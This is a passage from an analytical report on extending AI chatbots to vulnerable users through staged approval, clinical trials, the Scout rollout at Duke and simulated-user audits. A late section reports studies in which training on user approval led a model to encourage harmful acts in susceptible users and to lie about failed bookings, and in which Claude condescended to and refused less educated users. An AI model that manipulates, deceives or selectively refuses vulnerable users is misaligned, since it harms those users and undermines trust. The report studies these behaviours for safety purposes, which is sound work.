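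3. Conditional general use can begin once the chatbot has proved safe and effective in enough different contexts. Clinics could then use it more widely, or consumers could get it directly, but only for the uses and contexts already tested.
4. Monitoring continues indefinitely. A substantial model update or a new type of user leads to re-evaluation, and adolescents with mood problems would need an exploratory phase of their own. If evidence of harm emerges, the certifier can roll back the approval.

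This is close to staged expansion. Rollback is particularly useful because the certifier can withdraw approval for one group without taking the chatbot away from everyone else. Garcia and colleagues expect companies and policymakers to object to the delay, but argue that even a rare harm can justify strong caution if it is severe.

In their proposal, Garcia and colleagues explain what makes two groups adjacent only through examples, which are based on diagnosis. But their argument is about how people interpret replies, and people with the same diagnosis can interpret them differently. A severely depressed patient with delusions of guilt, for example, may read a reply more like someone with psychosis than like other depressed patients. Sanofi had a similar problem with its dengue vaccine when it sorted children by age, although previous infection mattered instead. It would probably be better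 to call groups adjacent only if they are similar in the trait that researchers expect to cause the harm.

Garcia and colleagues don't name a certifier either. The FDA would be an obvious candidate in the US, at least for products sold as treatments. Its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines these devices by their purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a psychiatric condition. The *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), also from the FDA, reports that the chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. That left out the general chatbots that many people with mental illness can already use.

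There are no numerical thresholds for moving to the next phase or for rolling back. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 patients with no cases. Doing this separately for ten groups would take 30,000 patients, and a major update might mean starting again. Bakirtzis and colleagues use mathematical models to estimate how likely a drone is to enter a dangerous state, so its designers can set a limit. It is much harder to build such a model for a conversation with someone in a psychotic episode.

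Other proposals give more detail on how to set thresholds. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google staff, calls for clinical and development teams to choose them for each application according to its risks. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) would require acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named people responsible for each step and a rollback procedure.

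Xu and colleagues also propose "silent deployment", in which an AI system processes real cases without affecting care while its developers record where it disagrees with clinicians. A chatbot company could similarly generate replies to vulnerable users' messages without sending them. OpenAI did something like this with past conversations before releasing GPT-5.6. The method is safe for users, but it can't show how they would have responded to the replies.

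### Applying the adult-to-child method to AI

ICH E11A, the guideline on extending drug evidence from adults to children, offers a more systematic way to compare two groups. The table adapts its main questions to chatbots, though only by analogy.

| Question about a drug | Equivalent for a chatbot | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Is the disease similar? | Do both groups have a similar need? | Adults want help with work, while teenagers want company |
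| Is it the same drug? | Is it the same model with the same safeguards? | Another company's app uses a different system prompt |
| Is exposure similar? | Do both groups spend similar amounts of time, with the same features and memory of past chats? | A lonely user talks to it for hours every night |
| Does the same exposure have the same effect? | Do both groups respond similarly to similar conversations? | A child believes a wrong answer that an adult would question |

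Safety evidence from one group might carry over to another for some uses but not others. If an adult and a 16-year-old ask for help with the same algebra problem, tests of the model's accuracy are relevant to both. Evidence about how adults respond to dieting advice is much less useful for predicting how a 16-year-old will respond. A company could rely on the adult evidence for algebra and run new studies on dieting advice.

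Exposure is probably the easiest of these to control. The company could limit usage time or switch off memory to keep new users within the range it has already studied, much as researchers adjust a child's dose. It would have to look at heavy users as well as the average, because use can be very uneven, even among professionals. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on Scout, a tool that searches patient records at Duke University's hospitals. The 20% of users who submitted the most tasks per active day accounted for 59% of all tasks.

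It is harder to know whether the new group will respond the same way. Matching drug levels across age groups would not have revealed that the effect of antidepressants on suicidal thoughts depends on age. For a chatbot, at least some of the evidence about how users respond has to come from the new group.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Drugs change much less often than chatbots. The FDA approved belimumab for children eight years after approving it for adults, and the adult trials were still relevant. OpenAI announced a new version of Luna for everyday chat about four weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6. The company could easily replace a model before a long study of vulnerable users ends.

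*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) suggests that after an update, engineers test only what changed and run regression tests, which check that the change hasn't broken anything else. This works if engineers can list the changes, but a newly trained language model may behave differently from its predecessor in ways nobody intended. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the model it replaced.

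A doctor can decide that a drug is unsuitable for a patient, choose a lower dose or order blood tests, as doctors in Tayside did with spironolactone. Someone who opens a general chatbot usually gets no such assessment or follow-up. A company that wants to admit one group at a time also has to work out which users belong to each group.

Chatbots also have far more uses than a drug does. Even a specialised tool is hard to test fully. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which lets Stanford clinicians ask questions about patient records. The team sorted the questions into 849 clusters of medical tasks and concluded that standard benchmarks were not enough to monitor the tool. The public uses general chatbots for much more than clinicians use ChatEHR for, so a certifier could test only a small fraction of the combinations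 of use and context, and would have to start with those most likely to cause serious harm.

Vulnerable people already use chatbots. If OpenAI holds back a new model from them, they will probably keep using the old one, which may be worse. Luna scored better on eating disorders than the model it replaced, so a long delay for teenagers might have harmed some of them. It is therefore useful to compare the new model with the old one. A company could give the new model to a small, randomly chosen share of consenting users and compare their outcomes with those of the rest, who would stay on the old one.

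One advantage chatbots have over drugs is that a company can withdraw a model from all its users at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. When a drug is withdrawn, patients may still have it at home.

### Scout's rollout at Duke

Hospitals can control who uses their software, which makes staged access easier. Scout lets a clinician ask about one patient's record and gives an answer with links to the evidence for each claim. It doesn't diagnose patients or recommend treatment, and during the rollout it kept no memory between tasks. Yeh and colleagues describe these stages:

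| Stage | Dates | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | September–December 2025 | 20 participants in seven specialties |
| Limited launch, first phase | 22 September–31 December 2025 | 213 users who had worked with the developers before |
| Security and governance review | January–April 2026 | Existing users, with further groups joining |
| Limited launch, second phase | January–8 July 2026 | 110 more users in specialist groups, then others by word of mouth |
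| System-wide access | From 9 July 2026 | 8,306 eligible accounts, after a short training course |

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026), each participant completed five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record system. Scout reduced the average time per case from 9.67 minutes to 6.03. Senior doctors scored the results without knowing which method the participant had used. The trial was designed to rule out a loss of more than half a point on a 0-to-10 scale, and it did so for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

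Evidence from one stage did not always decide whether the next could start. The limited launch began while the trial was still running, and more people got access during the security review. Yeh and colleagues also defined the stages afterward. The system-wide launch was closer to staged expansion, because it came after the trial, the security approval and confirmation from Duke's oversight committee. Within 29 days, 1,768 more people had started using Scout.

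The slower rollout gave the developers time to find two faults. In April 2026, clinicians testing Scout on discharge summaries noticed that it sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added the doses up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, so only people familiar with such notes could spot the mistake. The developers told Scout to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, and later extended this rule to all users. In May, they found that a failed search could in principle let Scout answer without evidence. They moved the check for evidence to just before the final answer and added two regression tests.

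Gao and colleagues had found neither fault when they manually checked five outputs from the trial. New uses and further testing can reveal problems that a small sample misses, even when the users are much the same.

Duke also set thresholds for sharing saved instructions, which it calls SmartTasks:

| Who can use the SmartTask | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| One clinician | No extra evidence, but the clinician checks every output |
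| About 1–5 people | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least five patient cases |
| About 6–20 people | At least 30 evaluated runs, including checks on safety, and a central review |
| All eligible clinicians | Formal approval and continuing automated checks |

Clinicians had saved 752 SmartTasks by early August 2026, but only two had been approved for use across the health system. Nobody had independently validated the thresholds, and the early ones are lenient. If each case is pass or fail, a SmartTask that fails 15% of the time has a 44% chance of passing all five cases. Even 30 runs without a failure leave an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate. That rate may be acceptable when a clinician checks the output, but it would not be for a chatbot talking to a suicidal person alone at night.

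Stanford expanded ChatEHR in a similar way, from 15 users in January 2025 to about 150 by June. After reviewing the pilot, hospital leaders gave about 7,000 clinicians access in September. An automated checker found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary during the pilot and 2.33 after the wider launch. The true figures may be lower, since the patient's record supported 11 of the 17 claims that a similar checker flagged at Duke. Still, the pilot's error rate was close to the later one, probably because the new users were also trained clinicians doing similar work.

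Neither hospital system tested what happens when patients talk to the AI themselves. When Duke extended Scout to psychiatry and behavioural health in 2026, the 40 new users were staff.

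## Trials of AI systems with human participants

Researchers have also run controlled trials in which members of the public or patients consult a chatbot themselves. Most cover only one kind of user, so checking whether results differ between groups usually requires comparing separate trials, which used different models and measured different things.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a trial of medical self-assessment with about 1,300 people. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models in the trial were 94.5% accurate when they worked directly from written descriptions of patients, but only 34.5% accurate when members of the public consulted them. It attributes most of the drop to people leaving out details or getting them wrong. A doctor trying the same models would probably have supplied those details automatically, so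 a pilot among doctors could have gone very well and revealed little about how the public would fare.

Missing details are only part of the problem. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 people in Germany, none of them medical professionals, a description of a real patient's symptoms and asked whether the patient needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or neither. About half then read ChatGPT's advice on the case, the rest read advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app, and everyone answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but hardly changed with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after).

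The researchers had given ChatGPT the complete description, so participants could not have left anything out. Either its advice was no better than their own judgement, or they didn't follow it when it was better. In separate interviews with 24 people, some mistrusted such tools or felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. The trial was rather artificial, since participants spent about four minutes on somebody else's symptoms and did not chat with either system. But the result for Ada shows that laypeople can benefit from advice, so they are not solely at fault.

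A chatbot can also ask users for details that they don't volunteer. Breda and colleagues, a team at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms of their own to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions, and their accuracy was about 28% higher on average. A list of possible diagnoses counted as accurate if its top five included the diagnosis that the user reported getting from a healthcare provider. Only 1,228 participants reported one, and this measure doesn't show whether people then acted sensibly on the list.

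The team also tested whether the chatbot was as accurate for people who don't own a Fitbit. Its accuracy was 72.6% in a panel of 1,509 people from the general US population, compared with 77.7% among the Fitbit users. Other companies could run this fairly cheap check before widening access. It would be more useful if they ran it separately for people with poor reading or failing memory, because a general panel includes too few of them to move the average much.

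### People with depression, anxiety or eating problems

The developers of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, have tested it in roughly the way a drug would be tested. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults through national advertising on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. For four weeks, 106 of them had unlimited access to Therabot and daily reminders to use it. The other 104 went on a waiting list.

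A review of the trial, the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, gives the average change in participants' scores on a standard depression questionnaire:

| Time since the start | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 |
| 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 |

Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, by amounts that researchers conventionally call large. Dartmouth's announcement *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) mentions an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, which includes improvement that would have happened anyway, since people on the waiting list improved too. The difference between the groups, 3.5 points at four weeks, is a better estimate of Therabot's effect, though it may still be too high because participants knew which group they were in. About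 27% of participants were also getting other treatment, and some 60% had a university degree, so they weren't typical patients.

The trial left out some of the people at greatest risk. Veeva's *chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, a copy of the registry entry, states that the researchers would exclude people being treated for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. This was a reasonable precaution in a first trial, but it means the results apply to adults who are unwell yet fairly stable. A company couldn't use them to justify opening a similar chatbot to everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis.

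Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies, but only after it had sent them. They intervened 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,100. At that rate, a million people using it as much would receive over 120,000 replies that needed correcting, and a consumer app is unlikely to have anyone reading every reply.

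The trial therefore tested Therabot together with the staff who supervised it. An app that copied the chatbot without the supervision might not be as safe, just as spironolactone seems to have done more harm where doctors skipped the blood tests.

Readers of later papers could easily miss how often staff had to step in during the Therabot trial. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, which describes a pilot of a therapy chatbot for students, cites the trial as having had no adverse events. That may be correct, since a worrying message that staff deal with in time need not count as an adverse event.

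Other trials have had similar safeguards. In the student pilot, therapists could monitor the conversations, and any mention of self-harm or abuse was supposed to alert a human immediately. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports that 8% of participants in another pilot triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that nobody needed a call. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* describes a trial in young adults in which researchers switched the chatbot off outside scheduled sessions, so participants could not have used it in the middle of the night, when someone who can't sleep might want it most.

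Therabot was still not available to the public in August 2026. Dartmouth announced in July that more trials were finishing or about to start, but gave no results. People can use it only in approved studies, and Heinz could not say when or whether it would go on sale (Valley News, 2026). Some participants in the first trial were disappointed when it ended, so the team now includes a formal hand-off in each study. A company that withdraws a chatbot from a vulnerable group might need a similar hand-off, because stopping can be hard on people who have come to rely on it.

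Heinz also told the newspaper that using Therabot for mental health symptoms is very different from using ChatGPT. Therabot's success is therefore only weak evidence about general chatbots, and it may not extend to other patients. Shroff (2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*) reports that a chatbot did not help with anxiety or depression in women during pregnancy or after birth. This doesn't prove that such women respond differently, because a different chatbot might have helped them.

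### Loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the larger trials of how regular chatbot use affects people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The participants' average age was 40, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or partner.

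The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned a type of conversation, which was personal, non-personal or open-ended. All nine resulting groups used ChatGPT. Loneliness fell slightly on average, and so did time with other people. Because there was no comparison group without a chatbot, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change.

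#### What the random assignment showed

We can learn more from the trial about the differences between versions. The table shows the estimated differences in participants' scores at the end of the trial, where a negative number means less loneliness, dependence or problematic use. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence from 1 to 5.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
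|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice v. text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice v. text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal v. open-ended conversation | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These differences are all statistically significant, but they are tiny. The analysis also holds time spent with ChatGPT constant, although the version people used affected that time. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for text. If more time does harm, the analysis leaves out any harm the engaging voice did by increasing use. I would therefore not treat it as evidence that an expressive voice is safe.

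Some effects depended on how participants were doing at the start. Personal conversations reduced emotional dependence among those who began with more of it. Among people who already socialised little, they slightly reduced socialising further. A company that looked only at the average could easily miss this second effect. But Fang and colleagues tested many such combinations, and a few would probably have come out significant by chance.

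The baseline questions about dependence also came rather late, after participants had used ChatGPT for a week, so anyone who had become attached to it in the first few days would have seemed dependent from the outset.

#### What heavy use can and can't show

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less social than lighter users. This is the trial's best-known finding, but it is only a correlation, because nobody assigned participants to heavy use. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that doesn't account for anything that happened later.

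Fang and colleagues also looked for traits that went with worse results. People who became attached to others easily, or who avoided their own emotions, tended to end up lonelier. Those who had used companion chatbots before, trusted ChatGPT more or saw it as a friend tended to be more dependent on it. But they were asked about trust and friendship only at the end, so these feelings could just as well have resulted from dependence.

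The analysis of traits was exploratory, and Fang and colleagues say it needs controlled follow-up, but it is still useful for choosing whom to study next. If previous use of companion apps does predict dependence, a company could recruit a few hundred such users, who probably can't be identified by age alone, and compare them with other people on the same version.

In a trial reported by 404 Media, researchers paired some students with another student and others with a chatbot instructed to be friendly and supportive. Both groups sent about eight to ten messages a day. Loneliness fell significantly among students who texted a human, but not among those who texted the chatbot. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* cites the trial as Li and colleagues (2026). Texting a stranger might therefore help a lonely new student more than texting a chatbot.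 The chatbot does not appear to have harmed these students, but it could still take the place of something that would help some of them more.

### Adolescents

Very few experiments have tested how adolescents respond emotionally to chatbots. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of the evidence, calls research on mental health and emotional support in this age group urgent and underdeveloped. It warns that results like those of Fang and colleagues don't automatically apply to adolescents. There is more evidence from education, including a large field experiment with high school mathematics students, but a good result in maths lessons doesn't help much in judging how a chatbot affects a lonely adolescent.

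Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) came closer to answering that question in *I am here for you*. They recruited 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 in the US. About a third of the children had a mental health diagnosis, and 58% had used a companion app. Each parent and child read two short conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot acts like a friend, says it cares and promises to be there. In the other, it is plainly machine-like, says that AI has no feelings and talks about what many students experience.

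Among adolescents who gave a usable answer, 66.8% preferred the friend-like chatbot and 13.8% the machine-like one. Parents also preferred the friend-like chatbot, but by a smaller margin (53.4% to 28.8%). Adolescents rated it 3.62 out of 5 for emotional closeness, compared with 2.83 for the machine-like one, and they also trusted it more. Their helpfulness ratings for the two chatbots did not differ significantly. This suggests that a company could make a chatbot feel less like a friend without making it much less useful to adolescents, although many would like it less.

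Kim and colleagues can't tell which feature of the friend-like chatbot made the difference, because the machine-like version was cooler and more awkward as well as admitting that it had no feelings. A warm chatbot that occasionally reminds the user it is a machine might do nearly as well and would be worth testing.

The experiment also found that adolescents who chose the friend-like chatbot were more anxious and stressed, and had worse family relationships, than those who chose the machine-like one. Their anxiety score was 51.3, compared with 44.9 for the other group, on a scale where 50 is about average for their age. So the first group was roughly as anxious as other young people, while the 35 or so who preferred the machine-like chatbot were less anxious than average. This fits the worry that vulnerable adolescents are drawn to friend-like chatbots, but it is also consistent with most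 adolescents being drawn to them.

For the study, the adolescents read the conversations but did not talk to either chatbot themselves. Reading and answering questions took about 15 minutes, which is long enough to measure a first impression but not dependence.

#### Why there are so few experiments

Much of the gap exists because research protections for children require low risk or a reasonable balance of risk and benefit. Researchers can easily justify having children read two harmless conversations with a parent's permission, but it is much harder to justify asking 12-year-olds to use a chatbot for a month because the researchers suspect it will make them dependent, especially if some are already depressed. Trials with adults avoid this problem by setting a minimum age of 18, as the Therabot trial did.

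Researchers can also test a chatbot for young people without involving any young people. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) used artificial users and clinical experts to assess one. Reviews often combine teenagers with people in their twenties. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, one such review, found that chatbots helped overall, but that generative ones had less consistent effects than those that select from prepared replies.

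Still, the protections allow some useful trials. Many adolescents already use friend-like chatbots outside any study. A trial could recruit some of them, with their parents' permission, and switch half to a plainer style or a daily time limit. The switch would reduce their exposure, and the trial could show within a few months whether they became less dependent or more upset. Researchers would have to watch for distress at the switch, since some may have few other people to talk to.

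### Older adults and people with psychosis

Several of these trials were open to older adults but provide little evidence about them. Kopka and colleagues' participants were 31 on average. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the average age was 39.9, with a standard deviation of 11.6. If ages followed a normal distribution, about 15 of the 981 participants were over 65. Fang and colleagues found that older participants tended to be more dependent on ChatGPT by the end of the trial, but with so few people over 65, this is mostly a comparison of younger and middle-aged adults.

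People with dementia are even less likely to have taken part. They would have had to find the study online, understand the consent form and remember a daily task for a month. Someone who could do all this would not be typical of the people a company should worry about. A better trial might recruit through memory clinics and have a carer report on what happened between visits.

Trials have usually excluded people with psychosis on purpose, as the Therabot trial did. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* mentions a pilot with hospital inpatients that had no incidents but excluded high-risk patients, such as those who were actively psychotic. According to its registry entry on Syfrah, a trial that adds a chatbot like ChatGPT to ordinary therapy accepts people over 65 but excludes anyone who has ever been diagnosed with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

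None of these trials can therefore test Garcia and colleagues' argument that a reply which suits most people may feed a patient's delusion. The exclusions protected the participants, but patients outside the trials can still use ChatGPT at home. A small study on a ward, with staff present and patients who have started to improve, would carry some risk, though it may well be less than the risk some of the same patients face after discharge.

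### Rare harm and long exposure

Even a trial that admitted everyone would have to be very large to detect rare harms. By the rule of three, if none of Therabot's 106 users had suffered a particular harm, the true rate could still have been nearly 3%. If a chatbot doubled the risk of a psychiatric emergency from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Enrolling mainly people at higher risk would reduce that number, but researchers tend to exclude them.

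Trials don't always report harms. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found no serious adverse events attributed to a chatbot in the studies it reviewed, but many of those studies did not report adverse events at all. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a broader review from August 2026, which collected 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and listed 22 types of harm. The reviewers concluded that it was still unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how they affect users.

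Slides by Patricia Areán on the FDA's website recommend that trials of these tools report a "number needed to harm", the number of people who would have to use the chatbot for one more of them to come to harm. The slides also cover errors that needed correction and whether there are populations for whom the treatment doesn't work. If researchers recorded these consistently, they could pool small trials, as the FDA did with antidepressants. Areán has been a paid consultant to Slingshot, which may give her an interest in how regulators treat such products, but her advice would make trials more demanding.

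Pooling would not fix the short exposure. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 5.32 minutes of ChatGPT use a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening passes that total on the second evening. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that earlier trials of this kind lasted three to five weeks, with five or ten minutes of conversation either daily or every three days.

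Longer trials are possible even though companies often replace their models. Researchers could let the model change during a trial and compare people who use the current version with people who use no chatbot. That would show whether a year of chatbot use is harmful, though not which model caused the harm.

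## Tests with simulated vulnerable users

Simulated users can stand in for people whom researchers would hesitate to enrol in a trial, such as a patient in a psychotic episode or a depressed 13-year-old. A tester or a language model plays the vulnerable person and talks to the chatbot. Clinicians or another model then grade the replies. Nobody comes to harm if the chatbot does badly, so a company can run thousands of these conversations before it opens the chatbot to a new group.

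Tests with simulated users measure only what the chatbot writes. A simulated patient can't get worse, so graders have to judge which replies would harm a real one. The results are useful only if the simulated patient talks like a real one and the graders can recognise a harmful reply.

It is easier to make a simulated patient sound realistic than to make it react as a real patient would. *SimAI* (2026) builds simulated patients from psychological models. Mental health professionals and trainees rated these patients as realistic, but the paper notes that this does not establish that the same mechanisms drive real patients' behaviour. A simulated patient could therefore sound convincing and still respond to a careless reply in a way that no real patient would.

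### The Oxford audit

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes 810 conversations between simulated users and nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. The team, led from Oxford, University College London and the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote 30 user profiles. Each combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky plan or become a substitute for other people.

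Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user profile in three conversations with every model, with instructions to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. Each conversation ended when Sonnet succeeded or after ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The chatbots did worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Their replies tended to get worse as a conversation went on, so a test of single replies would have missed much of the problem. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, later replies improved by only about 0.4 points on average over the next five exchanges.

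The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six aims, and the chatbots scored significantly better with them. This fits Garcia and colleagues' argument that a reply which suits most people can be wrong for some patients. A company relying on tests with healthy adults would therefore have been too optimistic. But the grader judged which replies were concerning partly by what clinicians expect to harm such patients, so the experiment can't confirm that those replies would harm them.

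To check the grading model, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of individual exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.49 and with each other's at 0.41. This is reassuring about the model, but if clinicians disagree this much about a single reply, a pass mark based on their judgement can't be very precise.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Because Claude models had simulated the user and graded the replies, the researchers repeated Claude's test with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's score rose to 1.90. They conclude that bias between related models does not explain Claude's first place. This is probably right, but the size of Claude's lead is uncertain because they did not repeat the test for the other eight models.

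Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Companies have since replaced most of the nine models tested. The researchers connected to the models directly instead of using the consumer apps, which may add safety filters, system prompts and memory of past chats. Because the simulated users were trying to provoke bad replies, the University of Oxford warns against treating the results as estimates of how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

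Microsoft AI paid for the clinicians' ratings and employs the senior researcher. Its own chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

### How a model can come to treat some users worse

Two experiments from 2024 examined why a chatbot might behave worse with vulnerable users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied training on user approval, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in many chat apps. Companies get this feedback for free, and it seems a natural way to make a chatbot more helpful.

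Researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win the approval of simulated users. In one set-up, users told a therapy chatbot that they felt tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Of these users, 98% rewarded sensible advice. The other 2%, whose profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in to the temptation. By the end of training, the model gave the 2% that encouragement and still gave everyone else sensible advice.

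Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original, but they did not include users like the 2%. A pilot without vulnerable users has the same limitation, though in this case the training itself had created the extra risk to them.

Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by mixing in ordinary safety training, as much as three quarters of the data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve some test scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often worked better. In a different set-up, with a booking assistant, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

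Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and decided which ones were susceptible and what they would reward. They therefore showed that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any company's training had done so. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This made the general worry about training on approval more credible, but the flattery was widespread, so it is not evidence that the model had singled out susceptible users.

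A model may also give some users worse answers without any special training. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on the same multiple-choice questions with and without short biographies of different users. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English than when there was no biography. Accuracy dropped most when the biography combined both traits. On 1,000 science questions, the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

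Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. In some refusals, Claude said that the question seemed to be beyond the user's experience, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. The researchers read the refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of them.

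The models are old, and the biographies were partly caricatures written by another model. People rarely introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. But a chatbot with memory may learn about a user's schooling or first language over time and could treat them differently as a result.

A company can check for this quite cheaply by asking the same questions on behalf of different kinds of users and comparing the answers. It should repeat the check after every major update.

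### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of features and restrictions within ChatGPT, which still runs on the same models. OpenAI applies it to users who say they are 13 to 17 and to accounts that its system estimates belong to someone under 18.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes these main features:

- Study Mode guides a student through a problem with questions and hints. During Study Hours, which a parent or teenager can set, new chats start in this mode.
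- A homework reminder is supposed to notice when a student wants a shortcut and suggest Study Mode.
- Parents who link their account to their child's can block use at certain times and receive alerts about some dangerous conversations. OpenAI added eating disorders to the subjects covered.
- The chatbot should avoid romantic language, should not encourage emotional dependence and should not imply that it has feelings. The app also reminds teenagers to take breaks.

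OpenAI gave new protections to an existing group of users and did not withhold access until those protections had passed an outside test. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, welcomed a separate experience for minors but asked how often alerts failed, how long they took and how many families had linked their accounts. They wrote for the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, which then tested the product.

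### OpenAI's scores for under-18s

Twelve days before the launch, OpenAI had published its first scores for users under 18, along with new versions of GPT-5.6. The table gives the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules for teenagers.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
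| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

Replies about eating disorders remained the weakest, with about one in five breaking the rules. The test examples were some of the most difficult from real use, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations should be much lower.

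The rise in the eating disorder score from 0.635 to 0.810 is weak evidence that the new models are safer for teenagers with eating disorders. OpenAI mentions gains in two other subjects, age-restricted goods and sexual content, but also writes that it observed no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. By a simple test, a rise from 0.635 to 0.810 would be significant with about 50 independent examples per model, so OpenAI presumably had fewer examples or used a stricter test.

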